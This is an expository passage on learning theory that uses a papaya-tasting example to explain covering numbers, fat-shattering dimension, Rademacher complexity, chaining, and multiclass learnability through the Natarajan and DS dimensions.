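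The logarithm of the covering number for convex sets in the plane can't grow more slowly than 1/√ε. A regular polygon with k sides inscribed in a disc leaves k thin caps between the polygon and the circle. Adding any selection of caps to the polygon gives a convex set. Each cap has an area of order 1/k³, so two sets that differ in at least a quarter of the caps are at a distance of at least order 1/k². There are at least exp(k/8) selections for which every pair differs by this many caps. Taking k of order 1/√ε makes the distance of order ε, which gives the bound.

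So N(ε) is finite but grows exponentially in 1/√ε, whereas for half-planes it is at most polynomial in 1/ε. Benedek and Itai's upper bound on the sample size is then of order 1/ε^1.5. Under this bound, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many papayas, compared with slightly more than twice as many for half-planes.

If P is instead uniform on a circle, uniform convergence fails, because the polygon whose corners are the sampled points meets the circle only at those points and so has probability 0 and frequency 1. The class of convex sets is also unlearnable here, unlike the class of finite sets. Divide the circle into 2, 4, 8, … equal arcs, and each time take the convex hull of every second arc together. This hull meets the circle only in the chosen arcs. The construction gives infinitely many convex sets, any two of which disagree on exactly half the circle, so no finite number of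 rules covers them at a distance below 1/4.

| Class and distribution | VC dimension | N(ε) | Learnable under P | Uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, uniform on [0,1] | 1 | about 1/(2ε) | yes | yes |
| Finite sets and complements, uniform on [0,1] | infinite | 2 | yes | no |
| Convex sets, uniform on a square | infinite | exponential in 1/√ε | yes | yes |
| Convex sets, uniform on a circle | infinite | infinite for ε < 1/4 | no | no |

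### The entropy condition

Vapnik and Chervonenkis found in 1971 exactly when uniform convergence holds under one distribution. Let Δ(x₁, …, xₘ) be the number of labellings that the class produces on a particular sample. Subject to measurability, uniform convergence holds under P if and only if

E[log₂ Δ(x₁, …, xₘ)] / m → 0 as m grows.

The expected value is the *entropy* of the class on m points. It averages over samples from P, whereas the growth function takes the maximum over all samples. The entropy divided by m is the number of bits per example by which the labels can vary, and it must approach zero as m grows for uniform convergence to hold.

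For the finite sets on [0,1] and the convex sets on the circle, a sample almost surely consists of m different points that the class shatters, so the ratio stays at 1. On the square, most sampled points lie inside the polygon spanned by others. Each labelling by a convex set corresponds to the corners of the polygon around its tasty points, so Δ counts the subsets of the sample that form the corners of a convex polygon, including subsets of fewer than three points. By Pavel Valtr's formula, k random points in a square form the corners of a convex polygon with probability (C(2k − 2, k − 1)/k!)². For 100 points, this gives an average of about 15 billion labellings, or roughly 2³⁴ out of a possible 2¹⁰⁰. The ratio is therefore at most 0.34 at 100 points. It is below 0.12 at 1,000 points and keeps falling, since the entropy grows only like the cube root of m.

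### From one distribution to all of them

If a class has VC dimension d, its covering numbers are bounded under every distribution by a function of d and ε alone. Golovnev and colleagues prove a simple version. Take M rules from the class that are pairwise more than ε apart, and draw about 2·ln(M)/ε random points. With positive probability, every pair of rules disagrees on at least one point, so the M rules label the points in M different ways. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, M is at most a polynomial of degree d in the number of points. Since the number of points grows only like ln M, solving this inequality shows that M is at most (4e/ε)^(1.58d).

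David Haussler removed the excess from the exponent in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991). The usual form of the result is

N(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)·(2e/ε)ᵈ for every distribution P.

For half-planes at ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.7 million, compared with 4.6 billion from the simpler argument. The sample size depends on N(ε) only through its logarithm, and the bound on ln N(ε) falls only from about 22 to 14. The exponent d is the best possible in general.

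In the other direction, suppose the class shatters d points and P is uniform on them. The distance between two rules is then the fraction of these points on which they disagree. Most pairs of labellings disagree on about half the points, so many rules are far apart. Kulkarni uses this to show that N(ε) is at least exp(2d(1/2 − 2ε)²) for ε < 1/4, which is exp(d/8) at ε = 1/8. If the VC dimension is infinite, we can choose d, and therefore N(ε), to be as large as we like. Covering numbers are therefore bounded over all distributions exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

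Covering numbers can be finite under every distribution without having a single bound that holds for all distributions. The class of finite sets is an example. For any distribution P, some finite number k of points carry all but ε of the probability that P assigns to single points. Every finite set is within ε of a subset of these k points, so N(ε) is at most 2ᵏ. A learner who knows P can therefore work out a sufficient sample size, but no sample size is enough for every P.

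Finite VC dimension thus guarantees learnability under any known distribution. The learner compares only finitely many rules, so the proof avoids the measurability problem that arises with uniform convergence. *Learning by Distances* (Ben-David, Itai and Kushilevitz, 1990) proves the result without the complicated measurability conditions of earlier proofs.

Knowing P can reduce the number of papayas the newcomer must taste even when the VC dimension is finite. Golovnev and colleagues consider n yes-or-no features and n rules, one for each feature, that call a papaya tasty if it has that feature. The VC dimension is log₂ n, rounded down. Suppose one feature occurs in half of all papayas and each of the others in 1%, all independently. If the newcomer knows which feature is common, two rules are enough to cover the class at distance 0.02, so the required sample size does not depend on n.

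A learner who doesn't know this may be misled by coincidences. Suppose the common feature determines taste, and three of six papayas are tasty. A given rare feature matches all six labels with a probability of about one in a million, so among a million features we expect about one to match by chance. Ruling out such matches takes a number of examples that grows like ln n. Malte Darnstädt and colleagues had shown that knowing P reduces the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order d, and this example reaches that limit. For the class of all labellings, knowing P helps by at most a constant factor, because knowing how common an object is doesn't help predict its label.

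### Families of distributions

The newcomer might know only that P belongs to some family, for instance that it is one of several seasonal patterns. The class is learnable for the family if one learner and one sample size work for every P in the family. Benedek and Itai conjectured that the class is learnable in this sense exactly when its covering numbers are bounded over the family. The conjecture agrees with the known results for the two extreme cases, a single distribution and all distributions.

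Kulkarni confirmed the conjecture in several further cases. For a finite family of distributions, the learner can run a separate method for each one and compare the resulting hypotheses on fresh examples. The conjecture also holds for all mixtures of finitely many distributions. In another case, a fraction 1 − λ of the papayas comes from a known distribution and the rest from an arbitrary unknown source. For any λ above zero, however small, the class is learnable for this family only if its VC dimension is finite, because two rules at distance ε under the unknown source are at distance at least λε under the mixture. Covering the class for all mixtures is therefore as hard as covering it for all sources.

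With λ = 1%, the finite sets and their complements are thus no longer learnable. But the failure only concerns errors below 1%. Choosing between "everything is tasty" and "nothing is tasty" still gives a true risk of at most 1%, which may be enough for the newcomer.

*A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* (Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues, 1994) refuted the conjecture with a class that is not learnable for a family of distributions, although its covering numbers are bounded over that family. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar construction, with an infinite list of features in place of the finite one. Each object is an infinite sequence of entries 0, 1 or 2, and rule fⱼ gives the label 1 if entry j is 0. Under distribution Dᵢ, entry i is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Every other entry j is 0 with probability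 εⱼ, 1 with probability εⱼ, and otherwise 2, where εⱼ = 1/log₂(j + 255).

Under any Dᵢ, the rules far down the list almost always give the label 0, so one of them can represent nearly all the others. The cover consists of this rule, the rules before it and fᵢ, about 2^(1/ε) rules in all for every i.

Suppose now that the distribution is Dᵢ and the true rule is fᵢ, but the learner doesn't know i. On every example, entry i is 0 when the label is 1, and 1 when the label is 0. Another entry j shows the same pattern on all m examples with probability εⱼᵐ. These probabilities shrink so slowly with j that their sum is infinite for every m. With three examples, an average of about 166 of the first million entries match by chance. More examples eliminate these, but there are always others further down the list. The learner can't tell which matching entry is i, and a wrong choice has a true risk of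 1/2. So although each distribution has a small cover, the learner doesn't know which cover to use.

Hopkins and colleagues then ask how much a learner must find out about P. A learner can use unlabelled objects to estimate the distances between rules. They require these estimates to be accurate for all pairs within some set G of rules, and any given rule to belong to G with high probability. Such estimates are enough for learning if the covering numbers are bounded over the family and the learner knows which rules are in G. Conversely, every learnable class allows such estimates if the learner need not know G. Neither condition is equivalent to learnability. The construction with the impostors meets the weaker condition, even with perfectly accurate estimates on G, but is not learnable.

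To show that the stronger condition is not necessary, they use n features, each with a typical value shared by, say, 90% of papayas. The typical values are unknown, and each rule calls a papaya tasty if a particular feature is present. Every rule then gives the same label to 90% of papayas, so a learner can return the more common label and have a true risk of about 10%, however many features there are. But if n is large, some feature will probably have its untypical value in every papaya of a small sample. The learner therefore can't pick out a large set of features and be sure of their typical values. Combining such examples, with increasing numbers of features and decreasing variation, gives a class that is learnable to any accuracy without meeting the stronger condition.

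A single number like the VC dimension probably can't fill the gap. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, proved that no dimension with whole-number values can both identify the learnable combinations of class and family and bound their sample sizes. Such a dimension allows only countably many growth rates, but the required sample can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks, so some learnable case needs a sample that grows faster than all of them allow. Their result does not exclude measures that take a separate value at each ε, as the covering number does. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) considers learners that must protect the privacy of individual examples, and identifies convex families of distributions for which some class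 of generalised thresholds can't be learned privately from a sample of any size.

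## Real-valued functions: covers and shattering at a given scale

The newcomer may want to predict how tasty a papaya is, not just whether it is tasty. Suppose taste and softness are both measured from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is now a function f from [0,1] to [0,1], and its loss on a papaya of softness x and taste y is |f(x) − y|. Taste presumably doesn't rise and fall much as softness changes, so the newcomer considers only functions whose *total variation* is at most V. This is the total distance f travels up and down as x goes from 0 to 1. Formally, it is the least upper bound of the sums |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| + |f(x₂) − f(x₃)| + … over all increasing sequences of points in [0,1]. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 has total variation 2.

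The simplest way to extend the VC dimension to real-valued functions is to give each point a threshold and find the largest number of points on which the functions can pass above and below the thresholds in every pattern. With all thresholds at 1/2, functions of total variation V can produce every pattern on any number of points, because m points need only m − 1 changes of size V/m. The dimension is therefore infinite for every V above zero. Lecture notes for UCSD's *MATH 281C* point out the same problem for non-decreasing functions, although these functions have finite covering numbers at every scale. The problem arises because this dimension counts changes of any size, even though a change of 0.001 in a function's value changes the loss by at most 0.001.

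### Shattering with a gap

Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire solved this problem in 1994 by requiring a minimum gap between high and low values. A class *shatters* the points x₁, …, x_d at gap γ if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some f in the class satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at every point marked high, and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at every point marked low.

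The *fat-shattering dimension* at gap γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters in this way. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. Many other papers use γ in place of γ/2, so their dimension at γ is the dimension at gap 2γ.

For functions of total variation at most V, the dimension is 1 + ⌊V/γ⌋ whenever γ is at most 1, where ⌊V/γ⌋ is V/γ rounded down. To see that it is at least this large, we put all thresholds at 1/2 and let the functions take the values 1/2 + γ/2 and 1/2 − γ/2. The pattern on d points that needs the most variation alternates between high and low and needs (d − 1)γ, so every pattern can be realized if (d − 1)γ ≤ V.

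Using different thresholds at different points can't increase the dimension. Suppose the class shatters d points, listed in increasing order. Let f follow the pattern high, low, high, … and let g follow the opposite pattern. Between two neighbouring points, a difference in thresholds may reduce the change required of one function, but it increases the change required of the other by the same amount. The changes in f and g therefore add up to at least 2γ over each of the d − 1 steps, so one of the functions has total variation at least (d − 1)γ. For V = 1, the dimension is 3 at gap 0.5, 11 at gap 0.1 and 101 at gap 0.01.

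A weaker restriction on the wiggles may not keep the fat-shattering dimension finite. One such restriction uses the steepest slope of a line from each point of the graph to any other. It requires only that, for every t, the softnesses where this slope exceeds t make up at most a fraction L/t of the interval. *Bounded variation separates weak and strong average Lipschitz* (2025) shows that such functions can swing up and down in any pattern at the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because the steeper slopes occupy shorter stretches. The fat-shattering dimension is therefore infinite at every gap up to L/3.

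A class of linear functions can have finite dimension even with infinitely many parameters. Suppose the objects are vectors of length at most R, with any number of coordinates, and the class consists of the functions w·x with w of length at most B. The dimension at gap γ is then at most (2BR/γ)². Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the equivalent bound in the other convention, and *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) cites their theorem.

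The proof again compares opposite patterns. Suppose the class shatters k vectors, and write a pattern as signs sᵢ = ±1. Adding the inequalities for the pattern and its opposite cancels the thresholds and gives 2B·|s₁x₁ + … + s_kx_k| ≥ kγ. If the signs are random, the squared length of this sum is on average at most kR², so for some pattern its length is at most R√k. Hence 2BR√k ≥ kγ, which rearranges to the bound k ≤ 4B²R²/γ². With B = R = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the dimension is at most 400 for any number of coordinates, whereas the VC dimension of half-spaces grows with the number of coordinates.

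### Covers in place of labellings

The proof of uniform convergence for two labels relied on counting the labellings of a sample. Real-valued functions usually produce infinitely many lists of values on a sample, so the proof has to count only lists that differ appreciably. The *empirical covering number* N(α, m) is the smallest number n such that, for any m points, we can choose n functions so that every function in the class is within α of one of them at all m points. The chosen functions may depend on the points and need not belong to the class. These covers use distances only on the sample, unlike the covers for a known distribution P, so the learner needn't know P. For two-label rules and α below 1/2, N(α, m) equals the growth function.

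We can bound this number for total variation 1 by a direct count. We go through the m papayas in order of softness and start a new block whenever the function has moved more than 0.1 from its value at the start of the current block. There are at most ten blocks, since ten restarts would need a total variation above 1. We then replace the function on each block by its starting value, rounded to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The resulting step function is within 0.15 of the original at every papaya. There are at most m⁹ ways to place the blocks and 10¹⁰ ways to choose their values, so N(0.15, m) ≤ 10¹⁰·m⁹. For 1,000 papayas this bound is 10³⁷, compared with about 10³⁰¹ ways to assign them two labels.

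A cover of the functions also gives a cover of their losses, because |f(x) − y| and |g(x) − y| differ by at most |f(x) − g(x)|.

### Rademacher complexity

The modern way to get from covers to uniform convergence uses a measure of how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each sampled point to get signs σ₁, …, σₘ, each +1 or −1. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class F on the sample is

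Rad(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/m)·(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₘf(xₘ)) ],

where the expected value is over the coins. For a single function it is zero. For the class of all functions with values −1 and 1 it is 1, if the points are distinct, since some function matches every sign.

The ghost-sample argument links this quantity to uniform convergence. With σᵢ deciding whether the i-th real and ghost examples change places, it shows that the expected value of the largest gap, in either direction, is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/m if the values lie between 0 and 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality the gap rarely strays far from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

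|average on the sample − true average| ≤ 2·Rad + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where Rad is the largest value over all samples of size m.

For the linear functions, Rad is at most BR/√m, by the same averaging over random signs that bounded their fat-shattering dimension. With B = R = 1 and 10,000 examples it is at most 0.01. For a finite family of N functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most r, *Massart's lemma* gives

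Rad ≤ r·√(2 ln N/m).

An infinite class needs a cover first. Replacing every function by its approximation costs at most α, and Massart's lemma handles the approximations. After shifting the values to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, this gives

2·Rad ≤ 2α + √(2 ln N(α, m)/m).

The complete bound on the gap is about 0.35 for total variation 1, the cover with α = 0.15, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The cover's radius contributes 0.30 of this, and more examples would not reduce that part. A finer cover would reduce it but would also be larger.

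### Chaining

Chaining avoids having to settle on one radius. Take covers at radii r₀ = 1, r₁ = 1/2, r₂ = 1/4 and so on, measuring distance by the root-mean-square difference on the sample, and write N₂(r) for the size of the smallest cover at radius r. Approximate each f by a member fᵢ of every cover, starting with f₀ = 0, and write

f = (f − f_k) + (f_k − f_{k−1}) + … + (f₁ − f₀).

Each difference fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ has size at most rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁ = 3rᵢ. There are at most N₂(rᵢ)·N₂(rᵢ₋₁) such differences, so Massart's lemma applied to each level gives

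Rad ≤ r_k + Σ 6rᵢ·√(ln N₂(rᵢ)/m), summed over i from 1 to k.

The fine covers are large, but their contribution is multiplied by a small radius. Richard Dudley's classical bound has an integral in place of the sum. In the form that Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, quote,

Rad ≤ 4α + (10/√m)·∫₀¹ √(ln N₂(α + t)) dt.

For functions of bounded variation, ln N₂(r) is at most C/r for some C that depends on V. This follows from the bound for non-decreasing functions in the UCSD notes, because any function of bounded variation is the difference of two non-decreasing ones. The terms of the sum shrink like √rᵢ, so they add up to a constant, and the chaining bound is of order 1/√m. The best bound from a single cover, found by balancing α against √(C/(αm)), is only of order m^(−1/3). Halving that bound takes eight times as many examples, compared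 with four times as many with chaining.

### Finding the right scale

A class can be learned to any accuracy if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap, as it is for bounded variation. *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett et al.) proves that this condition is also necessary when the scores have suitable random noise. With no assumptions on the scores, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the absolute and the squared loss. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013) survey this result in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* and list its extension to other losses as an open question.

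It is harder to determine which guarantees hold for a class whose dimension is finite at one gap but infinite at smaller ones. A class has uniform convergence *at scale* γ if, for every ε > 0, a large enough sample ensures with high probability, for every distribution, that all the functions' sample averages differ from their true averages by less than γ + ε. Similarly, a class is agnostically learnable at scale γ if some learner's true risk comes within γ + ε of the best in the class.

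Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and David Haussler proved in 1997 that finite dimension at gap γ gives uniform convergence at scale cγ, with a constant c of at least 10. Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, a 1998 paper reissued with a correction, reduced the constant to anything above 2. Philip Long showed in 2001 that finite dimension at gap γ is enough for agnostic learning at every scale above γ/2, which is the best possible. The corresponding question for uniform convergence stayed open until May 2026, when Aiyer and colleagues proved that the following are equivalent for any bounded class and any γ > 0:

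- the class has uniform convergence at scale γ;
- the class is agnostically learnable at scale γ/2;
- its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap larger than γ.

The class of all functions with values between 0.45 and 0.55 shows where the factor of two comes from. It shatters any number of points at gap 0.1 and none at a larger gap, so γ = 0.1. Sample averages and true averages both lie in this range, so they differ by at most 0.1. They differ by that much for a function that is 0.45 on the sampled papayas and 0.55 on all others. But a learner that always predicts 0.5 is within 0.05 of every function in the class. No learner can guarantee a smaller error, since each unseen papaya may have a score of 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability. ERM can have an error as large as 0.1, because it may fit the sample perfectly and choose the wrong end of the range everywhere else.

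The learner that reaches scale γ/2 in general therefore uses a method of Bartlett and Long rather than ERM on the class. Given a sample and a new papaya, it builds a cover of the class on all these points, picks the member that best fits half of the sample, and predicts with it.

The older proofs lost a factor of two in constructing the cover. They collected as many functions as possible that were pairwise more than γ apart, which gives a cover at radius γ. Uniform convergence at scale γ needs radius γ/2, because the ghost-sample step doubles the radius. Aiyer and colleagues build the cover directly, by repeated refinement. Suppose a constant approximates the functions to within 0.5, and γ = 0.1. At each sampled point, they mark a function high if it is at least 0.05 above the constant, low if it is at least 0.05 below, and otherwise leave the point unmarked. These partial labellings have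 VC dimension at most d, the fat-shattering dimension. By a known theorem, there is a set of at most about m^(O(d ln m)) complete labellings such that each partial labelling agrees with one of them wherever it is defined. Moving the approximation up or down at each point according to the matching complete labelling reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.275. Further rounds reduce it to 0.1625, then 0.106, halving its distance from 0.05 each time.

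The theorem of May 2026 gave a sample size of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, while Long's bound for learning had ε³ in place of ε². In October, Alon and colleagues removed the logarithmic factors for uniform convergence. Their sample size for a gap of at most γ + ε is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the same as for two labels, and some classes need a sample of that order.

Dudley's bound was too weak for this purpose because its first term is 4α. With α = γ/2 and the doubling from the ghost sample, it leaves an error of 4γ. The weakness arises because successive approximations may lie on opposite sides of f. The distance between them can then equal the sum of their radii, however close the radii are. For example, approximations at radii 0.060 and 0.055 can be 0.115 apart. Alon and colleagues shift each approximation towards the previous one without increasing its radius, which reduces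 the distance to at most √(0.060² − 0.055²), or 0.024. This reduces the first term to α but requires somewhat larger covers.

The 1998 paper also contained an error, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and three colleagues found. The paper's method predicts a new score from noiseless examples by binary search, testing whether the score is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The proof bounded the probability of a wrong answer for a threshold fixed in advance, but the later thresholds depend on the papaya being scored. Chervonenkis had to explain a similar slip to Khurgin in 1965. The corrected method tests every threshold on a fine grid and predicts the fraction of them that the score is judged to exceed. With m − 1 examples, its expected error is at most d/m + γ/2, up to an arbitrarily small amount. For total variation 1 and γ = 0.1, 219 examples bring this bound to 0.10.

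### How fast the covers grow

Let γ* be the critical gap, above which the fat-shattering dimension is finite and below which it is infinite. Aiyer and colleagues found three regimes for the growth of ln N(α, m) with the sample size m.

| Radius α of the cover | Growth of ln N(α, m) | Can it be this fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Below γ*/2 | proportional to m | yes, for every class |
| Between γ*/2 and 2γ* | at most of order (ln m)² | nearly, for some classes, if α < γ* |
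| Above 2γ* | at most of order ln m | yes, for some classes |

In the last regime, a fixed number k of sampled papayas and their scores is enough to reconstruct any function in the class to within α on the whole sample. If the scores are rounded to b values, there are at most (bm)^k reconstructions, and the logarithm of this bound grows like k ln m. Functions of bounded variation have γ* = 0, so they are in this regime at every radius, which agrees with the count of step functions.

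The 1997 paper left open whether (ln m)² could be improved to ln m. This improvement is possible above 2γ* and essentially impossible below γ*, but the answer between γ* and 2γ* is unknown. At exactly γ*/2 the answer depends on the class. A single constant function covers the functions between 0.45 and 0.55 at radius 0.05, but for another class with the same critical gap, the logarithm of the cover size is of order at least m/ln m. Aiyer and colleagues also apply their theorem to comparing generative models, and they leave open the best bounds for other measures of distance. For root-mean-square distance, Alon and colleagues have since obtained covers at radius γ/2 + ε whose size depends on m only through d. The logarithm of that size is of order d·ln³(1/ε), and they ask whether a single factor of ln(1/ε) would be enough.

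### When one exact value is enough

With two labels, a class that is learnable from clean data is also learnable from noisy data. This rule fails when labels are exact real numbers, because a single one can carry unlimited information. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that goes back to Bartlett et al. The following is a small variation on it.

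Suppose papayas come in varieties numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and each function in the class has a list of bits b₀, b₁, b₂, …, of which finitely many are 1. Its value on a papaya of variety j is

(3/4)·bⱼ + (1/8)·(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

The second term is always below 1/4, so the value is at least 3/4 if bⱼ = 1 and below 1/4 if bⱼ = 0. Since the bits can be chosen freely, the class shatters any number of varieties at gap 1/2, and its fat-shattering dimension at that gap is infinite. By the 2026 theorem, no learner can learn the class agnostically at a scale below 1/4.

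Yet if some function in the class gives every score exactly, one papaya is enough. A score of 0.15625 is below 1/4, so it consists of the second term alone. Multiplying by 8 gives 1.25, which is 1.01 in binary, so the bits are 1, 0, 1 and then zeros. From these bits the newcomer can work out the score of every variety. Rounding the scores to two decimals would destroy nearly all of this information. Averaging can also make a class unlearnable from exact values. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) constructs a class that is learnable from exact values, although the class of its expected values under random choices is not. Averaging in this way does preserve agnostic learnability.

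Attias and colleagues found a dimension that determines whether a class can be learned from exact values. Suppose the learner knows the true function's values on all but one of n objects. Several functions may agree with these values, and the learner must choose one of their values on the remaining object as its prediction. A strategy fixes this choice for every such situation. A function's error count is the number of objects on which the strategy would be wrong by more than γ if that function were the true one. The *γ-OIG dimension*, named after the one-inclusion graph that records these situations, is the largest n for which there are n objects and finitely many functions such that, under every strategy, at least one of the functions has an error count above n/3. A class is learnable in the realisable setting exactly when this dimension is finite for every γ between 0 and 1. In the example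 with varieties, the dimension is 1 at γ = 0.1, since with two or more objects the known values determine the function and no strategy errs.

Every ERM learner succeeds if and only if a stronger condition holds, namely that the *γ-graph dimension* is finite for every γ. This dimension is the largest number of objects that can be assigned fixed values so that, for every subset of the objects, some function in the class matches the values exactly on the subset and misses them by more than γ on the rest. So in realisable regression, uniform convergence, the success of every ERM learner and learnability are three different properties, whereas with two labels they coincide.

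Voting among ERM hypotheses, which gave optimal rates for two labels, helps with real-valued functions only for some classes. *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou, 2026) studies the median of three functions that each fit a separate sample exactly. If the γ-graph dimension is d, order d/ε examples are enough to bring the expected probability of an error above γ down to ε. For some classes, any learner that must return a member of the class needs a further factor of ln(1/ε). The paper also constructs a learnable class with OIG dimension 3 and infinite graph dimension. Any learner that combines finitely many members of this class, and always predicts a value within the range of their predictions, can be wrong by more than γ with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the sample size.

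## Unlimited labels, and how far any dimension can reach

When scores are exact real numbers, a class can be learnable even though some ERM learners fail on it. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues found in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) that the same can happen when the labels are names, if there is no limit on how many names there are.

### Stamped papayas

Suppose the island has 1,000 papaya trees, and a cooperative owns some set A of them. Every papaya from a tree in A carries a stamp that lists all the trees in A, and all other papayas are unstamped. The newcomer knows which tree each papaya comes from and has to predict its stamp exactly. The rule h_A assigns the label "A" to trees in A and "*", meaning no stamp, to all others. The class contains h_A for every set A, including the empty set.

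Suppose all trees supply the same number of papayas and there is no cooperative, so the right answer is always "*". The newcomer buys 20 papayas and finds no stamps. One ERM learner returns the rule for the empty set, which is correct for every tree. Another returns the rule for the set of all unsampled trees, which also fits the sample perfectly but predicts a stamp for at least 980 of the 1,000 trees, so its true risk is at least 0.98.

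The class is nevertheless easy to learn. The good learner returns h_A if it has seen the stamp A, and otherwise the rule for the empty set. Its true risk exceeds ε only if stamped papayas have probability above ε and the sample contains none. The chance of drawing such a sample is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so (1/ε)ln(1/δ) papayas are enough. At ε = δ = 0.05 that is 60, however many trees there are. When there is no cooperative, the bad learner needs about 3,000 papayas on average to get its true risk down to 0.05. If there are infinitely many trees, and A can be any finite set or all but finitely many trees, no sample size is enough for the bad learner. Uniform convergence fails for the same reason, so whether a learner succeeds depends on which of the perfectly fitting hypotheses it chooses.

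Daniely and colleagues suggest as a rough principle that a good ERM learner considers few hypotheses for any given target. The good learner here chooses only between the true rule and the rule for the empty set. The bad learner may return any of an enormous number of rules when no example in the sample reveals the true one.

For some classes, every proper learner fails. Suppose the newcomer knows that the cooperative owns exactly 500 trees, and the market sells only fruit from the other 500. Answering "*" everywhere would be perfect, but that rule is no longer in the class. A proper learner has to name 500 trees, and 20 unstamped papayas give it almost no information about which of the remaining trees belong to the cooperative. Averaged over the possible sets A, its true risk is at least about 0.49. According to *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues,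 2025), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that some learnable classes have no successful proper learner.

### The Natarajan dimension

In the late 1980s Balas Natarajan proposed two ways to extend the VC dimension to more than two labels. One of them, the *Natarajan dimension*, is the largest number d of objects for which we can pick two different labels for each object so that the class produces all 2ᵈ ways of choosing one label from each pair. The no-free-lunch argument applies to these objects just as it does to a set shattered with two labels, so a class with infinite Natarajan dimension is not learnable.

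The *graph dimension* works like the γ-graph dimension for real values, but it uses fixed reference labels instead of fixed values and counts any difference from them as a miss. It is finite exactly when the class has uniform convergence, and it determines how many examples the worst ERM learner needs.

For the stamps, the graph dimension is 1,000. With "*" as the reference label for every tree, the rule h_A differs from the reference exactly on A, and A can be any set of trees. But the Natarajan dimension is only 1. If the class shattered two trees in Natarajan's sense, at least one of the two labels for the first tree would be a stamp A. Only h_A gives a tree that stamp, so the second tree's label would be fixed, but shattering requires that it can take either of two labels.

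If there are k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension. The two are therefore either both finite or both infinite, and either one determines whether the class is learnable. The stamps show that a gap of log₂(k) can occur, since the class uses 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labels and its graph dimension is 1,000 times its Natarajan dimension. With infinitely many trees, the graph dimension is infinite but the class is still learnable, so the graph dimension no longer determines learnability. Natarajan asked in 1989 whether the Natarajan dimension still does, and it took more than thirty years to find that it does not.

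### The DS dimension

The Natarajan dimension misses some obstacles to learning because it is based only on sets of labellings that contain every combination of two labels per object. The pairing argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem requires only that each candidate labelling have a partner that differs from it just on the object the learner has not seen. In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used this weaker condition to define a new dimension.

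A *pseudo-cube* on d objects is a finite, non-empty set of labellings such that, for every labelling in the set and every object, the set contains another labelling that differs from it only on that object. The *DS dimension* of a class is the largest d for which its labellings of some d objects contain a pseudo-cube. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube is the set of all 2ᵈ labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

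With more labels there are other pseudo-cubes. Suppose one papaya can have the labels a, b or c and another the labels 1, 2 or 3, and the class produces only the six combinations a1, b1, b2, c2, c3 and a3. These form a ring in which each combination differs from one neighbour in the first label only and from the other in the second label only. They are therefore a pseudo-cube, and the DS dimension is 2. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because no two labels for the first papaya both occur with the same two labels for the second.

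If the true labelling is a random member of a large pseudo-cube, then by the pairing argument the learner errs on each unseen object with probability at least 1/2.

This argument requires a finite set, since we can't weight infinitely many labellings equally. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where it fails for an infinite set. The construction starts with a rule that answers 0 everywhere. For every rule and every object, it adds a rule that differs only on that object, where it gives a label that no earlier rule used. Each rule then has a neighbour at every object, yet the class has DS dimension 1 and is learnable.

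### Why finite DS dimension is enough

Brukhim and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had already shown that the condition is necessary, so the remaining step was to construct a learner.

The construction starts from a very weak predictor. Let d be the DS dimension, and suppose the learner knows the labels of d papayas and must predict the label of one more. The possible labellings of the d + 1 papayas contain no pseudo-cube. If there are finitely many, we can therefore find a labelling and a papaya such that no other labelling differs from the chosen one only on that papaya. When that papaya's label is hidden and the other d labels match the chosen labelling, the learner predicts the label that this labelling gives. We then remove the labelling and repeat with the rest, which also contain no pseudo-cube. Once we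 have removed every labelling, each has at least one papaya on which the learner would predict correctly. If we hide one of the d + 1 papayas at random, the learner is right with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

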